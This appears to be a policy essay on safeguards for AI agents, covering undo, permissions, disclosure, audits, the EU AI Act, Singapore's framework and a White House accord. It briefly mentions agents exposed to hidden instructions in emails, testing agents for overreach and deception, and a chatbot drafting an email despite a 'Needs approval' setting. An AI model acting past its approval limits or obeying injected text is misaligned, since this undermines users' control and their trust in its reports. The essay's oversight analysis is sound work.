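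Making an agent's actions reversible is a good way to limit the harm from complacency, because people can undo a mistake even if nobody was watching when it happened. A developer can make more actions reversible, for example by having the agent move emails to a recoverable folder instead of deleting them. In a Collective Intelligence Project survey, three-quarters of respondents thought automatic refunds for an AI system's financial mistakes were very important. But a refund can't undo every consequence of a mistake, such as a family missing a wedding because the agent bought the wrong ticket.

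Users should also be able to undo permissions. When Michael and Roesner tested Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, in mid-2026, they found no way within the app to revoke its access to a folder. Old sessions kept the permission, though new ones started without it. Only six of the 21 permission systems they reviewed from research clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

A notice that an email comes from an agent doesn't change what the agent can do, and its effect on perceived control is hard to predict. Vermont's food labels may have made shoppers feel more in control, but Britons who read that AI would help run public services felt less in control.

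A right to refuse gives people more, but only if they have a usable alternative. If a letting agency's AI answers repair requests within an hour and its staff take three weeks, a tenant with a broken boiler cannot really refuse. People who think dread is informative will support this right because it makes a risk voluntary. The right also protects people who object to a machine making certain decisions, however well it performs.

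Letting people refuse an agent can increase the total harm. The prescription agent in the earlier hospital example prevented 45 serious errors a year overall. If one patient in twenty refused it, and those patients faced the same risk as everyone else, it would prevent about 43. Two extra errors a year may be acceptable for the sake of consent, but the number would be much higher if half the patients refused.

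**Inspection and disclosure.** Users cannot test an agent's aims themselves, so each of the four views gives a reason to let outsiders do it. *Trustworthy agents in practice* acknowledges that there is no rigorous, standard way to compare how well agents resist hidden instructions in the emails and web pages they read. Companies use their own tests, which nobody verifies independently.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" describing how an agent behaves and how much it does without its user. A bank could then refuse to deal with agents that make payments unsupervised. But the certificates would not show whether an agent was misaligned, so inspectors would also have to test for overreach and deception.

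Incident reports would help developers avoid one another's mistakes and give the public better evidence than a few dramatic stories. But when reporting is voluntary, developers who report honestly can look worse than those who don't. If two developers each have 20 serious incidents in the same number of tasks, and one publishes all 20 while the other publishes two, the first developer's agents will look ten times as dangerous. A rule requiring both to report every serious incident, along with the number of tasks their agents performed, would remove that disadvantage.

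### What the EU, Singapore and the White House accord require

Two articles of the EU's AI Act bear directly on these safeguards. Article 14 covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI, which includes systems used in hiring, education, law enforcement and credit. The current text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to override or reverse its output and halt it in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar.

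Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness may not help much, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that training does not prevent the bias. However, the article also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and a regulator could cite this to demand evidence of how many errors overseers catch.

When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for policing and border control. If each person misses one false match in five, two people checking independently will both miss one in 25, but the rate stays at one in five if the second person trusts the first.

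These duties do not apply yet. *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, by the law firm Cooley, explains that the EU moved the main deadline for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, mostly because technical standards were not ready. The deadline for AI in products such as toys and medical devices is now 2 August 2028. An agent that manages a family's email would probably not count as high-risk even then.

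Article 50, which covers transparency, does apply to the household's agent. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, since 2 August 2026 providers have had to tell people when they are interacting with AI, unless it is obvious. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. A family using an agent privately has no duties under the Act, but the company that provides the agent must build in the disclosure.

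The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that agents that make bookings, write messages or buy things should disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. The non-binding guidelines also warn that people may stop noticing repeated disclosures, much as they stop reading approval prompts. DLA Piper's *Show your work* (2026) notes that a general banner such as "Services on this website use AI" is not enough.

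Under the guidelines, a message needs no disclosure if a person has properly reviewed it and sent it as the main correspondent. The mere opportunity to review it is not enough, so if the household clicks "allow" without reading a reply, the recipient should still learn that an agent wrote it. Because the agent cannot easily tell whether a person reviewed a message carefully before approving it, the safer default is to disclose every time.

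Singapore's framework deals with agents more directly. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes it as a best-practice guide, first published on 22 January 2026. Version 1.5, from May, recommends human approval at "significant checkpoints", which include irreversible actions, high-stakes decisions and unusual behaviour. It treats sending messages and making payments as irreversible. If nobody is available to approve an action, the agent should not take it.

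IMDA also recommends checking whether approval still works, for example by measuring how quickly people respond and how often they reject or change an action. It warns that a low rejection rate may mean people are rubber-stamping, although it could also mean that the agent rarely errs. An organisation could find out which by occasionally inserting a harmless test action that people should reject.

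The table compares the two frameworks. Other parts of the AI Act deal with incident reports and outside assessment.

| Safeguard | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 50 | Singapore's framework (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | Only the two-person check on biometric identification | No: IMDA considers continuous human oversight impractical at scale |
| Approval for irreversible or costly actions | Not specified | Recommended |
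| Automated review | Not specified | Recommended, to support human oversight |
| A working stop control | Required for high-risk systems | Recommended |
| Undo | Overseers of high-risk systems must be able to reverse output | Reversibility helps determine how closely people should supervise |
| Notice | Required when an agent deals directly with a person | Recommended for people who deal with an agent |
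| A right to refuse | None for the people affected | Recommends a human contact for complaints |
| Outside inspection | Not in these articles | Recommends regular audits, without insisting on outsiders |
| Disclosure of incidents | Not in these articles | Recommends logs and ways to report failures |

President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

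The accord had no dates until 3 December. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company must now form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, but faces no penalty if it does not. The next deadline, for minimum standards of internal control, is 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) also reports January dates for board reviews.

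Of the nine safeguards, the accord clearly covers only outside inspection. Each company will choose and pay its own auditor, who may hesitate to write a harsh report for fear of losing a client. The audits would be more convincing if the auditors could publish their findings and the company could not dismiss them for doing so.

### People who never chose the agent

Suppose a friend, Priya, emails the household about her illness. The agent reads and labels her message without asking anyone, as it does with 150 messages a week. The duty to inform in Article 50 covers only direct interaction, so unless the agent writes back, Priya may never learn that it read her message.

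A household could protect its contacts by keeping some of their messages away from the agent, but it has little incentive to do so. A better default would be for the agent to discard what it learns about other people once it finishes the task, and never to use one sender's message in a reply to another. The developer can set that default for everyone. Inspectors could test it by planting a secret in one email and checking whether the secret turns up elsewhere.

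Actions a family can easily undo may still harm other people. An agent might reserve rooms at five hotels to keep the family's options open, then cancel four on the last free day. The family loses nothing, but four hotels may have turned other guests away. An approval prompt would not prevent this, because the family benefits from saying yes. The agent needs a limit that its user cannot remove, such as one reservation per night.

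Sometimes the person instructing the agent is causing the harm. Michael and Roesner cite a June 2026 report by the journalist Brian Krebs that hackers had used Meta's AI support bot to take over Instagram accounts. Giving the bot's user more control would only have helped the hackers. The account owners needed the company to verify who was asking, or to warn them and wait a day before changing anything.

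Agents can also make decisions about people who never interact with them. The European Commission's guidelines note that Article 26 of the AI Act requires organisations to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them. Neither Article 14 nor Article 50 gives those people a right to refuse, although the EU's data protection law restricts significant decisions made entirely by automated means. If job applicants have no alternative, telling them that an agent ranked their applications only lets them complain about it.

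Counting harms can protect outsiders only if the count includes losses such as Priya's privacy, the hotels' empty rooms and the stolen accounts. Outsiders neither agreed to the risk nor gained from it, so developers also have reason to set stricter limits on harm to them than on harm to the user, who can choose whether to take the risk.

### Whether a control may exist mainly to reassure people

Some controls make people more comfortable but prevent little harm. A developer could add an approval prompt that users almost always accept, or a council could have an official sign every benefit decision an agent makes, even though the official hardly ever disagrees. Whether such a control is acceptable depends partly on its purpose.

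Consent can justify a control that prevents no errors. Users may want to approve an email because it goes out in their name, even if the agent writes better emails than they do. Reassurance can also do some good. In Dietvorst's experiments, people were more willing to use the better forecasts when they had a little control.

An approval also identifies who is responsible for the decision, which is fair only if that person could have decided differently. Otherwise, the approval prompt mainly shifts blame from the developer to a user who clicked "allow" on something they did not understand. Most people surveyed by the Collective Intelligence Project placed the main responsibility on those who build AI systems.

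The argument from legitimacy is strongest for public decisions. Someone who loses a benefit may accept the result more readily if an official who answers to the public made the decision and can hear an appeal. But an official who signs 300 decisions an hour has 12 seconds for each, and gives the agent's decisions official authority without adding any judgement. DLA Piper describes a useful standard from the EU's rules on labelling published AI text, under which human review counts only if the reviewer has the competence, information and time to judge the text, and real authority to change or reject it.

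The main objection is that false assurance can increase harm. Suppose a family keeps $500 in the account their agent can use. After the developer adds an approval prompt, they feel safe enough to keep $5,000 there. If the prompt stops one in ten of the mistakes that would empty the account, the family's expected loss is nine times what it was.

People may also discover that a control does less than they thought. Michael and Roesner found that Claude's chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though they had chosen the "Needs approval" setting. A draft is harmless, but the label was wrong. Users who find one misleading label have reason to doubt the others, and their trust can be slow to return.

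Reassurance may also address the wrong worry. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) reports that when voters were asked which worried them more, economic disruption or AI escaping human control, they leaned towards economic disruption. An approval prompt gives a worker no control over whether an employer replaces them with an agent.

A reasonable test of a control is whether people would still want it if they knew how little it prevented. Someone who wants to approve emails sent in their name probably would, but someone who relies on a prompt to catch dangerous commands probably would not, once they learned that testers had missed about six in seven of them. A developer can honestly offer email approval as a matter of choice, but should not present the command prompt as protection. Similarly, a council that keeps an official's signature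 for legitimacy should tell claimants how often that official has changed the agent's decision.
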